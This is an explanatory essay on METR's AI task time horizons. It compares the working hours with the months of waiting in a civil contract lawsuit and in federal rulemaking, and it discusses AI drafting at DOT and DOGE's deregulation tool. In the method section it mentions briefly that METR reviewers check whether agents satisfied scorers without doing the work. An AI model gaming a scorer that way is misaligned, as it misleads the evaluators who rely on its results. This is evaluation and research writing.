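# Working hours and waiting time: applying AI task horizons to legal and political work

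## What a task horizon counts and what it leaves out

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do by how long the same tasks take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of time horizons by model release date is now widely known outside the field, and the horizons on it have risen from a couple of seconds to about a working week.

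A week on METR's chart is roughly forty hours of one person working. The lengths of lawsuits, regulations, negotiations and political campaigns are given in calendar months and years, and for much of that time the people involved are waiting for a judge to rule, an opponent to reply or a hearing date to arrive. So even if AI systems can do a week's task today, it doesn't follow that a two-year lawsuit is about seven doublings away. How much a longer horizon extends AI's legal and political reach depends first on how many hours people work on such a matter and how many days they wait.

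### From a stopwatch to a horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find the bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a trading simulation run thirty times faster. Every task has an automatic scorer.

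Next, METR times people doing the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI gets, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline. The 2025 paper uses more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of its successful baseline times, which means multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task length is two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. One of the paper's main authors, in a later METR note on the limits of the measure, estimated that ordinary averages would come out about 25% higher.

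The calculation leaves out failed baselines. On the two suites of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 baselines succeeded. Someone who gives up after six hours has arguably shown that the task takes more than six hours, but the estimate of the task's length ignores that evidence. METR defends this by saying that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Still, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed baselines into account raised the AI models' horizons by 28–47%.

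Then AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent is a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages the loop of actions and results. According to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent gets six independent runs at each task. METR marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the agent satisfied the scorer without doing the work. The calculation does not use the time the agent took.

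The last step joins the human times to the agents' results. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the task's length in human time, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Fitting h and β separately for each agent makes the curve match that agent's successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h / 4^(1/β).

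Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86, a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. The same curve predicts that it will still succeed on one in five ten-hour tasks.

A 50% success rate also averages over tasks on which an agent's chances differ widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives such an agent a two-hour job may therefore be giving it one it can do reliably or one it will almost certainly fail, without knowing which.

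The 99% horizon would be useful for work where a single mistake can do serious harm. The formula can produce a figure, but METR's note on limits rules out treating it as a measurement, which would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even the 80% horizon depends on the 50% one, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot fit its top and bottom separately. An agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall because the agent got better at very long tasks.

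METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's data, by then 228 tasks and 26 AI models, by letting the line bend. The line came out nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Equal steps on METR's chart therefore need not represent equal gains in ability. A model that moves from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to five hours, although both moves are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons, which depends on release dates that the fit does not use.

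### What the clock records

A human baseline records one person working on one self-contained problem until it is solved. Some problems involve waiting for a machine. Training a classifier, for example, takes time however skilled the engineer is. METR's public explanation of the method gives no rule for whether the clock runs during such waits or during lunch breaks. This hardly matters for comparison with a lawsuit, because a machine wait within an eight-hour baseline can last at most eight hours.

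The tasks include no waiting for other people. METR's note states, "We have no tasks involving multi-turn interaction with a human," and gives the example of an AI with a three-year horizon. Because none of the tasks includes a manager, they cannot show whether that AI would replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager during a three-year project or one who does the whole project unsupervised. The note predates METR's suite of November 2026, which added longer and more open-ended tasks, but two of those additions, designing an AI evaluation and grading philosophical arguments, do not seem to involve exchanges with another party either.

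METR describes a time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate, not the length of time an agent can run alone. In serial labour, each step builds on the one before. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than a person, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can complete an eight-hour task well before the end of a working day.

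A lawsuit resembles debugging in that each ruling changes what the next filing has to argue. But a programmer can test a repair by running the program again, while a litigant has to wait for a court to decide. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) makes the general point that tasks in ordinary workplaces depend on other tasks, often require dealing with other people, and may have goals that change along the way.

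A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. METR's baseliners start each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelance contractor would. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own pending code changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The horizon scale therefore measures how long a task takes a newcomer. A lawyer who has worked on a file for a year might do a one-hour task in a fraction of that time, so an agent with a one-hour horizon would replace correspondingly less of that lawyer's week.

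A horizon measured on one kind of work also does not carry over to another. In follow-up work, METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for tasks that require operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Readers therefore cannot infer a horizon for legal drafting, let alone negotiation, from a chart of software tasks.

### The current figures

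METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) draws on evaluations of publicly available models, and the rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that the exponential trend continues on the enlarged suite, with models weaker where the work calls for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the strongest recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

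Those figures are second-hand and rounded. Doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase in a year. Both press accounts also give four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart, which is wrong for the 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days, close to seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, for models released from 2019 to 2025, though they already suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by a little more than three in a year.

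Estimates of the longest task horizons are uncertain because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and by early 2026 the strongest models were solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May, the level above which METR labelled its own measurements unreliable.

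Longer tasks help with this, but someone has to establish how long they take people. When METR (2026) released its previous enlargement of the suite in January, it had human baselines for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. Timing a week-long task means paying several professionals for a week each, and some of them will fail. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at forty hours could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

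The estimated growth rate is much less sensitive to measurement errors than the estimated horizon length. If every task length is off by the same factor, the line on the chart shifts up or down but its slope doesn't change, and in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation. He could not test one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks are longer than they look, and the slope would change too. On present evidence, it is reasonable to trust that horizons are doubling several times a year and to treat "a working week" as a rough estimate of their length.

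### Effort, elapsed time and the limit on speed

To compare such a horizon with the time a lawsuit or a regulation takes, one has to separate working time from waiting time. *Effort hours* are the hours people spend working on the matter. *Elapsed time* is the calendar time from its start to its outcome. *Latency* is the part of the elapsed time in which a party can only wait, for someone else or for a date, and the *waiting share* is latency divided by elapsed time. The *critical path*, a term from project management, is the chain of dependent steps that sets the shortest possible elapsed time, so a day's delay in any of those steps delays the outcome by a day.

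Let T be the elapsed time, E the time that work takes up on the critical path, and L the latency on it, all in calendar days. Then

T = E + L

Suppose an AI does the work s times faster and the waits stay as they were. The new elapsed time is E/s + L, and the matter as a whole speeds up by the factor

(E + L) / (E/s + L)

As s grows, E/s shrinks towards zero and the factor rises towards T/L, which it can't exceed even if the work takes no time. Since L/T is the waiting share, this limit is one divided by the waiting share. A matter that is half waiting can therefore go at most twice as fast, and one that is nine-tenths waiting at most 1.11 times as fast. The same reasoning gives Amdahl's law in computer science, which limits the gain from extra processors when part of a program has to run in sequence.

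Suppose a dispute takes 730 days from filing to judgment, and one side's lawyers put 100 effort hours into it, all on the critical path. At eight hours a day, that is 12.5 working days, or 17.5 calendar days including weekends. The latency is the remaining 712.5 days, so the waiting share is 97.6%. If the lawyers' work took no time at all, the dispute would end 17.5 days sooner, or about 2.4%. An AI that worked ten times faster than the lawyers would save 15.75 of those days, so further increases in speed could save less than two more. If the court cut its delays by 5%, the dispute would end more than 35 days sooner, about twice the saving from eliminating the lawyers' working time.

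Even 2.4% overstates the possible saving, because it assumes that all 100 hours are on the critical path. Lawyers do much of their work during waits, such as preparing a witness while a motion is pending or drafting the next brief before the other side has answered the last one. That work is off the critical path, so doing it faster doesn't change the date of the judgment. If 60 of the 100 hours fall during waits, an AI can shorten the case by at most the remaining 40 hours, or seven calendar days, and the largest possible saving drops below 1%.

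The invented dispute takes 100 hours of work spread over two years. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, so on METR's scale the dispute is well short of a one-month task. It is a little over one doubling beyond a forty-hour horizon, rather than the seven you would get by counting the full two years as working time. This assumes that legal work behaves like software and that a 50% success rate is good enough, and both assumptions are very uncertain. Even an AI that reached this horizon would bring the judgment forward by at most two and a half weeks, because the rest of the two years is waiting time.

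The time horizon measures how large a piece of work an agent has an even chance of completing. The gain in speed, s in the formula, is a different quantity that also depends on how long people spend writing instructions, checking the output and fixing mistakes. METR warns in its note that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in ways that take longer to put right.

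The bound assumes that L stays fixed while the work gets faster, and that assumption can fail. Part of one party's latency is time other people spend working. While the plaintiff's lawyer waits, the defendant's lawyer is writing and a judge may be reading, so some of that wait shrinks if AI speeds up their work too. Other waits are queues, which get longer if faster drafting brings in more files. The law fixes others, such as comment and notice periods, and AI cannot shorten those unless someone changes the rule. The calculation also covers only one matter at a time. An agent that cannot bring a single judgment forward by more than 17 days may still be able to work on a thousand disputes during the same two years.

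## Courts: the hours and the months in a civil lawsuit

No single source gives both the hours and the months for the invented dispute, so the hours come from a survey of trial lawyers about cases in American state courts, and the months come from the federal courts' own statistics. A contract dispute suits the comparison because state and federal courts both handle many of them. Plaintiffs brought 30,492 contract cases in federal court in the year to June 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). Suppose that a supplier sues a customer over an unpaid delivery, the two fail to settle, a court tries the case, and the loser appeals.

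### Where the hours come from

Researchers rarely see lawyers' bills. Surveys about real cases run into client confidentiality, and insurers' reports on legal costs seldom explain their methods. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a research organisation that serves the state courts, therefore asked lawyers to estimate the hours in a typical case. *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (Hannaford-Agor and Waters, 2013) describes the method, which the NCSC adapted from its studies of court workloads. The researchers divided a lawsuit into six stages, listed the usual tasks in each, and asked how long senior lawyers, junior lawyers and paralegals would spend on each stage in six common kinds of case.

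A group of experienced lawyers in New Hampshire first confirmed that the estimates looked reasonable. In August 2012 the NCSC sent the survey to all members of the American Board of Trial Advocates, about 6,500 lawyers. Joining the board ordinarily requires at least ten jury trials as lead counsel. The NCSC received 312 replies, 110 of them incomplete.

So the hours are recollections by fewer than 5% of the members, and much less reliable than METR's timed baselines. Many respondents found it hard to picture a typical case. One reported 200 hours of senior lawyers' time for opening a car-accident case. Hannaford-Agor (2013), in *Measuring the cost of civil litigation*, suspects this was a typing error for 2 or 20. Outliers like this are a reason to use medians. The mean for that item was 8.25 hours, and the median was 4.5. The estimates can also vary a good deal by location. For discovery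 in employment disputes, the median was 55 hours among lawyers in Texas and 138 among lawyers in California.

The estimates below are for one side of a contract dispute. They come from the National Center for State Courts' *Hours Expended by Attorneys, Paralegals and Expert Witnesses to Complete Litigation Tasks* (2013) and are based on replies from 88 lawyers. Each figure is the total hours worked by senior lawyers, junior lawyers and paralegals.

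| Stage | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case initiation | 15.5 | 35 | 70 |
| Discovery | 44.5 | 87.5 | 147.5 |
| Settlement | 15.5 | 24 | 42 |
| Pretrial motions | 25.5 | 50 | 79 |
| Trial | 71.5 | 142.5 | 225 |
| After judgment | 14.5 | 27.5 | 59 |
| Total | 187 | 366.5 | 622.5 |

A sum of medians only approximates the median of the whole, but it is close enough to give the order of magnitude. The same method gives 196 hours for a car-accident case and 472 for a professional malpractice case.

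### From complaint to appeal

The supplier's lawyer interviews the client, looks into the facts and drafts a complaint. After receiving it, the customer has 21 days to answer it or ask the court to dismiss the case, and often gets 51, according to an analysis of North Carolina's federal courts on the legal site JD Supra. If an AI drafted the complaint in a minute, the 21-day period would start sooner but would not be shorter.

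Discovery comes next. Each side demands documents and written answers from the other, consults experts, and questions the other side's witnesses under oath in depositions. In most complex civil cases this takes at least six months. Spread over seven months, the median 87.5 hours come to less than three hours a week for the whole legal team. The rest of the time, the team waits for replies to its requests, for expert reports, and for dates that suit both sides' lawyers and the witness.

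Either side may then move for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide the case on paper without a trial. According to JD Supra, the average time from complaint to that ruling in North Carolina's federal courts is about a year and a half, assuming discovery takes seven months. The other eleven months or so are spent on the opening papers, the motions and the judge's rulings. The survey's median for opening the case and all pretrial motions combined is 85 hours, or about eleven working days.

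If the case survives, it waits for a trial date. U.S. Courts reports that the median time from filing to a civil trial was 33.7 months in the year to June 2026, and it has stayed between 33 and 36 months since 2022. The trial stage takes more work than any other, and much of that work happens outside the courtroom. A car-accident trial usually lasts one or two days. Even if three people spent two eight-hour days in court, that would account for 48 of the 90 hours the survey gives for the trial stage, leaving 42 for preparation.

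The loser then has 30 days to file a notice of appeal. The median civil appeal, excluding prisoners' petitions, takes 11.5 months from that notice to the final decision, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A* (2025). The median time is 5.1 months from the notice to the last main brief, 4.3 months from that brief until the judges hear argument or take the case on the briefs, and 3.0 months from argument to decision. The survey's 27.5 hours for everything after judgment are probably too few for a full appeal, since lawyers asked about a typical case may have pictured one without an appeal. The supplier's case would last close to four years from complaint to appeal decision.

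Very few lawsuits reach trial. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* (2025) sorts the civil cases that federal courts closed in the year to September 2025 by the stage at which they ended. I exclude Northern Florida because it alone closed 148,428 cases, 42% of the national total, at a median age of 47.7 months. Of the remaining 206,815 cases, about a quarter ended without any court action and another 62% ended before the pretrial stage. Only 1,453, or 0.7%, ended at trial. The Florida closures probably also explain why the national median time from filing to disposition rose from 8.1 months to 22.5 and then fell to 6.9 in three successive years. The time to trial, which is based on far fewer cases, barely changed.

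### Who keeps the parties waiting

A procedural deadline limits only how late a party may act, so the customer could answer the complaint on the first day. But a defendant who may have to pay at the end has little reason to hurry, and a faster lawyer for the supplier cannot shorten the customer's 21 days. Three weeks to answer, several weeks to respond to each motion and 30 days to appeal add up to only a few months in a case that lasts years.

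More of the delay comes from what the opponent chooses to do. The customer's lawyer can ask for the extension to 51 days, resist requests for documents, move to dismiss, or hold back a serious settlement offer until the trial is close. Hannaford-Agor says that lawyers who have faced each other for years often cooperate, while less familiar ones tend to be cautious or test each other. She also contrasts the client who wants the case over with the client who insists on contesting every point of law. An AI that reduces the work of writing motions could help either client. If the second client used it, the case might take longer, because the other side has to answer each motion and the judge has to rule on it.

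The wait also depends on the court's own calendar. In U.S. Courts' *Table T-3* (2025), the median time from filing to the start of trial ranged from 15.6 months in eastern Virginia to 66.8 in eastern California. Those medians cover only 17 and 27 trials, respectively, and the mix of cases surely differs. But both courts follow the same Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, so national deadlines can't account for a fourfold gap. A party's request for a jury also matters. Jury trials began a median of 37.0 months after filing, compared with 28.6 for trials before a judge alone.

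Judges' decisions take time too. According to U.S. Courts' *CJRA Appendix A* (2026), 9,593 motions had been pending in the federal district courts for more than six months on 31 March 2026. On appeal, well over half the time passes after the parties have filed their main briefs. In civil appeals other than prisoners' petitions, the median wait from argument to decision is 1.2 months at the federal appeals court in New York and 5.9 months at the one in Washington, D.C., according to U.S. Courts.

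No statistic shows how much of the 33.7 months is due to rules, opponents or courts. The variation between districts suggests that the court's share is large, and a litigant's own AI has the least influence over that share. Litigants who cannot wait that long have other routes, such as arbitration or an emergency order.

### The waiting share of a contract case

The median hours for one side through the end of the trial come to 339, which is about 42 eight-hour working days, or 59 calendar days with weekends. The median time to trial is 33.7 months, or 1,026 days. If all 339 hours lay on the critical path, waiting would make up 94.2% of that time, and the largest possible speed-up would be 1 / 0.942, or 1.06. An AI that did all of the supplier's legal work instantly would bring the trial forward by at most two months out of nearly 34, and only if the court had an earlier date free.

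The two datasets cover different cases. The hours are for contract disputes in state courts and date from 2012, while the months are for civil trials of every kind in federal courts in 2026. The table shows how much the result changes under less favourable assumptions.

| Case | Work, calendar days | Elapsed days | Waiting share | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side, median hours | 59 | 1,026 | 94.2% | 1.06 |
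| One side, upper-quartile hours | 99 | 1,026 | 90.4% | 1.11 |
| Both sides, median hours | 119 | 1,026 | 88.4% | 1.13 |
| One side, median hours, eastern Virginia | 59 | 475 | 87.5% | 1.14 |

The row for both sides assumes that the opponents never work at the same time, so it overstates how much time AI could save. The whole table also overstates the savings because a senior lawyer, a junior lawyer and a paralegal can work in parallel, and they do much of their work during waits. The waiting share would fall to one half only if one side had about 2,900 hours of work on the critical path, more than eight times the survey's median. The largest commercial cases may well take that many hours, but large teams work on them in parallel.

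The waiting share is about as high in cases that end before trial, so the figure does not depend on choosing one of the rare cases that are tried. A contract case that settles after discovery takes about 147 hours of work, or 26 calendar days, while federal cases that reach the pretrial stage but not trial last a median of 15.9 months. The waiting share for these cases is about 95%. Cases that end with no court action last a median of 5.1 months, and if they take only the hours for opening and settling a case, their waiting share is 93%.

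### Three places on the horizon axis

On METR's scale, success in this lawsuit has to mean work as good as a competent lawyer's, whoever wins, because someone loses every lawsuit that goes to judgment. The three lengths below cover the case up to the end of the trial and are compared with a horizon of forty hours, the rough press figure for the strongest models. The comparison assumes that this figure carries over from software to legal work.

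| Way of measuring the case | Length in working hours | Doublings above 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All the work on one side | 339 | 3.1 |
| Filing to trial, read as working time | 5,628 | 7.1 |
| Longest stretch of connected work | 142.5 | 1.8 |

The middle row converts 33.7 months to working hours at METR's rate of 167 hours a month. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would reach the highest reading about 19 months after the lowest, so choosing the wrong reading could put a forecast off by up to that much.

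METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and by that rule the 339 hours of total effort are only partly a single task. Paralegals do more than a fifth of the hours, and two lawyers can prepare for two depositions on the same afternoon, so the serial labour is less than 339 hours. But most of the work depends on earlier steps. The complaint determines which facts matter, discovery produces the evidence for the motions, and the rulings on those motions determine what is left to try. Total effort is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of the task's length. At 339 hours, the case is also a two-month task, and METR (2026) notes, in discussing the limits of its measure, that most months-long tasks people do require collaboration. A two-month horizon on METR's self-contained tasks would not show that an agent could work with a client, a co-counsel and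 an expert witness for two months.

Elapsed time fails METR's rule completely, because most of the 33.7 months contain no work on the case, whereas a thousand maths problems in a row at least contain a thousand hours of work. METR's scale counts serial work, so if a lawsuit that lasts exactly two years were a two-year task, it would take one person 4,008 hours, working full time throughout. One side of the contract case takes 339 hours, or about two months of full-time work. The same person could therefore carry nearly twelve such suits at once over the two years, using the waits in one to work on the others.

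Elapsed time may still add difficulty that working hours don't capture. Over two years, a witness may move away, an appeals court may change the law, and the lawyer who made an early decision may leave the firm. An agent would have to return to a file after a long pause and recover the reasons for earlier choices. Good notes would help, and there is no evidence that this multiplies the difficulty by twelve. But METR has no tasks with such pauses, so its horizons don't measure the effect.

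The reading most favourable to AI measures a lawsuit by its longest connected stretch of work. That stretch is at most the 142.5 hours of the trial stage, because the survey does not record how preparation and courtroom days alternate. The great majority of cases never reach trial, and their stretches are much shorter. Replies and depositions break the 87.5 hours of discovery into many small pieces, and the 50 hours of pretrial motions cover several documents. On this reading, a forty-hour agent would already have about an even chance or better of completing most of the separate pieces of an ordinary lawsuit, provided that legal work is no harder for it than software work.

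This treats the lawsuit like the thousand maths problems, as a series of shorter tasks. In METR's example that works because the problems are independent, so a wrong answer to one doesn't affect the next. In a lawsuit, early choices limit later ones. If the supplier's lawyer never asks for the customer's internal emails during discovery, excellent preparation for trial will not produce them. Missing a deadline can end an appeal. In *Egbert Francis, Jr. v. Mary Locklear*, the district court entered its order on 25 June 2025, which gave Francis until 25 July to appeal. He filed his notice on 1 September at the earliest, and the appeals court held that it had no jurisdiction, so the quality of his arguments no longer mattered. A notice of appeal takes very little time to write, so how long a task takes is a poor guide to how much depends on it.

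How far the third reading understates the difficulty depends on how often a mistake in one stage loses the case. The harshest assumption is that all five stages up to the verdict must go right and that failures in them are independent. An agent that handles each stage well 80% of the time then gets through all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). On METR's curve, with the β of 0.86 used earlier and the median hours for each stage, an agent needs a horizon of about 590 hours to get through all five half the time. That is four times the longest stretch. It is also well above the 339 hours of the whole case, because the curve predicts some failures even on tasks far shorter than the horizon.

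Real courts are more forgiving than that. Judges often allow a party to amend a complaint or extend a deadline, and one poor deposition seldom loses a case. The waits also give people time to catch mistakes. A lawyer with three weeks before a filing deadline can read an agent's draft and correct it before it binds the client. If a competent person checks the work at each pause, the longest stretch is the better guide to the horizon an agent would need. For an agent running the whole case alone, the 339 hours of total effort would be a safer minimum.

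## Regulators: writing a federal rule with and without AI drafting

A federal agency writing a regulation controls much of its own calendar. It decides when to start, how many people to assign and when a draft is ready to publish. Faster work could therefore shorten a rulemaking by more than it shortens a lawsuit, because a lawyer can't make a court hear a case sooner. Since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to use AI to speed up rulemaking, mainly by cutting the hours that staff spend drafting rules and reading public comments.

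### From an idea to a rule in force

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the basic steps for making a federal regulation, or rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced rules through those steps in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). A new statute, a petition from an affected industry or the agency's own agenda may prompt a rule. Agency staff then gather information and present a concept to their managers. Officials told GAO that this early work has no set length and is sometimes a major part of the rulemaking process.

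The agency then writes the legal text and a preamble that gives its reasons. Economists, lawyers and subject specialists contribute, and they may have to estimate the rule's costs and benefits, the paperwork it requires and its effect on small businesses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted 14 internal milestones before it could publish a proposal.

If the rule is significant, for example because it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the draft goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews agencies' rules for the White House. An executive order generally gives OIRA 90 days from the formal submission, so earlier informal discussions don't count toward the 90 days. OIRA reviewed 12 of the rules in GAO's study, and 10 of them changed during the review, five in the legal text. One change to a rule on dietary supplements reduced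 how long firms had to keep reserve samples from three years to two.

Next, the agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites written comments. After the comment period closes, staff answer the comments, revise the rule and, if it is significant, send it to OIRA again. The agency then publishes the final rule with an effective date. Opponents can ask a court to set the rule aside, which can add months or years.

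| Interval | What sets its length | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Start to complete draft | The agency's workload and priorities | No general limit |
| OIRA review, before the proposal and before the final rule | Executive order | Generally up to 90 days each time |
| Public comment | Custom, since the Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum | Usually 30 to 60 days |
| Answering comments and revising | The agency's workload and priorities | No general limit |
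| Final rule to effective date | Administrative Procedure Act and Congressional Review Act | Generally at least 30 days, or 60 for a major rule |
| Court challenge | Mostly the court's queue | Months to years |

Even if the agency's own work took no time, a major rule would take at least about 300 days if everyone used the time allowed. That total includes two 90-day OIRA reviews, a 60-day comment period and a 60-day wait before the rule takes effect.

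Agencies can sometimes issue a rule without publishing a proposal first. GAO found that they did so for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules from 2003 to 2010, most often by invoking an exception for "good cause". When they skipped the proposal for a major rule, they often asked for comments anyway but did not always respond to them.

### Four years on average

For its 2009 study, GAO randomly selected 16 major or otherwise significant rules issued between January 2006 and May 2008, four each from the Department of Transportation (DOT), the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The averages below are calculated from GAO's figures for the individual rules.

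| Agency | Start to proposal, years | Proposal to final rule, years | Total, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| EPA | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| FDA | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| SEC | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| All 16 rules (rounded) | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

The slowest rule, an FDA rule on drug labelling for physicians, took nearly 14 years. The fastest, an SEC rule on electronic forums for shareholders, took eight months, though the SEC did not have to send its rules to OIRA at the time. Half the rules took three years or less, so a few very slow ones raise the average.

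GAO warns that the sample does not represent all agencies or all rules. The starting dates are the agencies' best estimates, and staff had sometimes worked on a subject for years before the official start. DOT's fuel economy rule for light trucks appears in the study as taking a little over two years, but it was one of a series that went back to the 1970s.

Workplace safety standards take even longer. In 2012, GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. According to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, a GAO director testified to the Senate that a quarter of the standards took ten years or more, and that in some cases GAO could not tell why. Experts and officials blamed extra procedural requirements, shifting priorities and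 the strict test that courts apply to OSHA's rules.

These figures are old, but the steps they cover still apply. The fixed intervals, two full OIRA reviews and a 60-day comment period, account for only about eight months of the 51-month average. During the remaining 43 months, the agency was working on the rule or the rule was waiting for agency staff to get to it. Agency officials told GAO that staff set some rules aside when other work became more urgent, while rules with a statutory or court deadline could move faster. Complexity also affected the time, but some rules below GAO's threshold for a major rule took nearly as long as the major ones, or longer.

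Nobody knows how those 43 months divide between work and waiting, because none of the agencies could give GAO staff hours for any of the 16 rules. Officials said they could not estimate the hours afterwards, since so many people contribute to each rule. DOT's aviation branch had tried to record staff time by rule, but the data were unreliable. GAO did obtain some outside costs from the EPA, which ranged from $100,000 for a rule on ethylene oxide emissions to more than $13 million for a group of seven drinking-water rules.

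So there is no waiting share to compare with the 94% for the contract case. At METR's rate of 167 working hours a month, 4.3 years is about 8,600 hours. Waiting would be half of that only if the critical path included about 4,300 hours of work, nearly thirteen times what one side puts into the contract case through the end of trial. A complicated drinking-water rule may well need that much work, though a small amendment surely doesn't. An AI that did the work quickly might therefore speed up a large rule by much more than the 1.06-fold limit for the lawsuit.

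### Twenty minutes for a draft

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that DOT planned to write regulations with its version of Gemini, Google's language model. More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation and staff could do the rest. DOT's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days.

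The 30-day target is the more ambitious of the two. The four DOT rules in GAO's study took an average of 18 months from start to proposal, including the first OIRA review. If an agency delivered a draft in one month and OIRA then took its full three months, this stage would take four months instead of 18. The same rules took another 21.5 months on average to go from proposal to final rule, so the average total would fall from 39.5 months to 25.5. That would be a speed-up of 1.55 times, far more than the supplier could achieve in the contract case.

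But a 20-minute draft would deliver only a small part of that. Before a proposal reaches OIRA, the department has to choose a policy, analyse its effects and get lawyers and managers to approve it. The plan would require all of this work, which has taken more than a year, to be finished in a month. At the demonstration, Gemini turned a few keywords into a document that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing that opens the comment stage. One staff member noticed that it seemed to lack the rule itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

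By the time of ProPublica's report, DOT had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published. It is not publicly known whether any DOT rule has since met the 30-day target. Two of the administration's technology officials doubted DOT's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". The Treasury also reported a tool that can both find regulations to rescind and draft the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

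The best-documented uses as of August 2026 come later in the process. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a generative AI tool that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. DOT uses AI agents to sort comments by subject and detect their sentiment. Such tools can shorten the work that follows a comment period, but the comment period itself, the 90 days for OIRA review and the wait before a rule takes effect have not changed.

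### 93% of the hours

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had a far larger plan. In July 2025 The Washington Post obtained a DOGE presentation about an AI tool for deregulation. According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, the presentation listed 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal regulations as ones the government could delete. Agencies were to use the tool to finish their own lists by 1 September, which DOGE expected to take under four weeks. DOGE wanted half of all federal regulations gone by January 2026.

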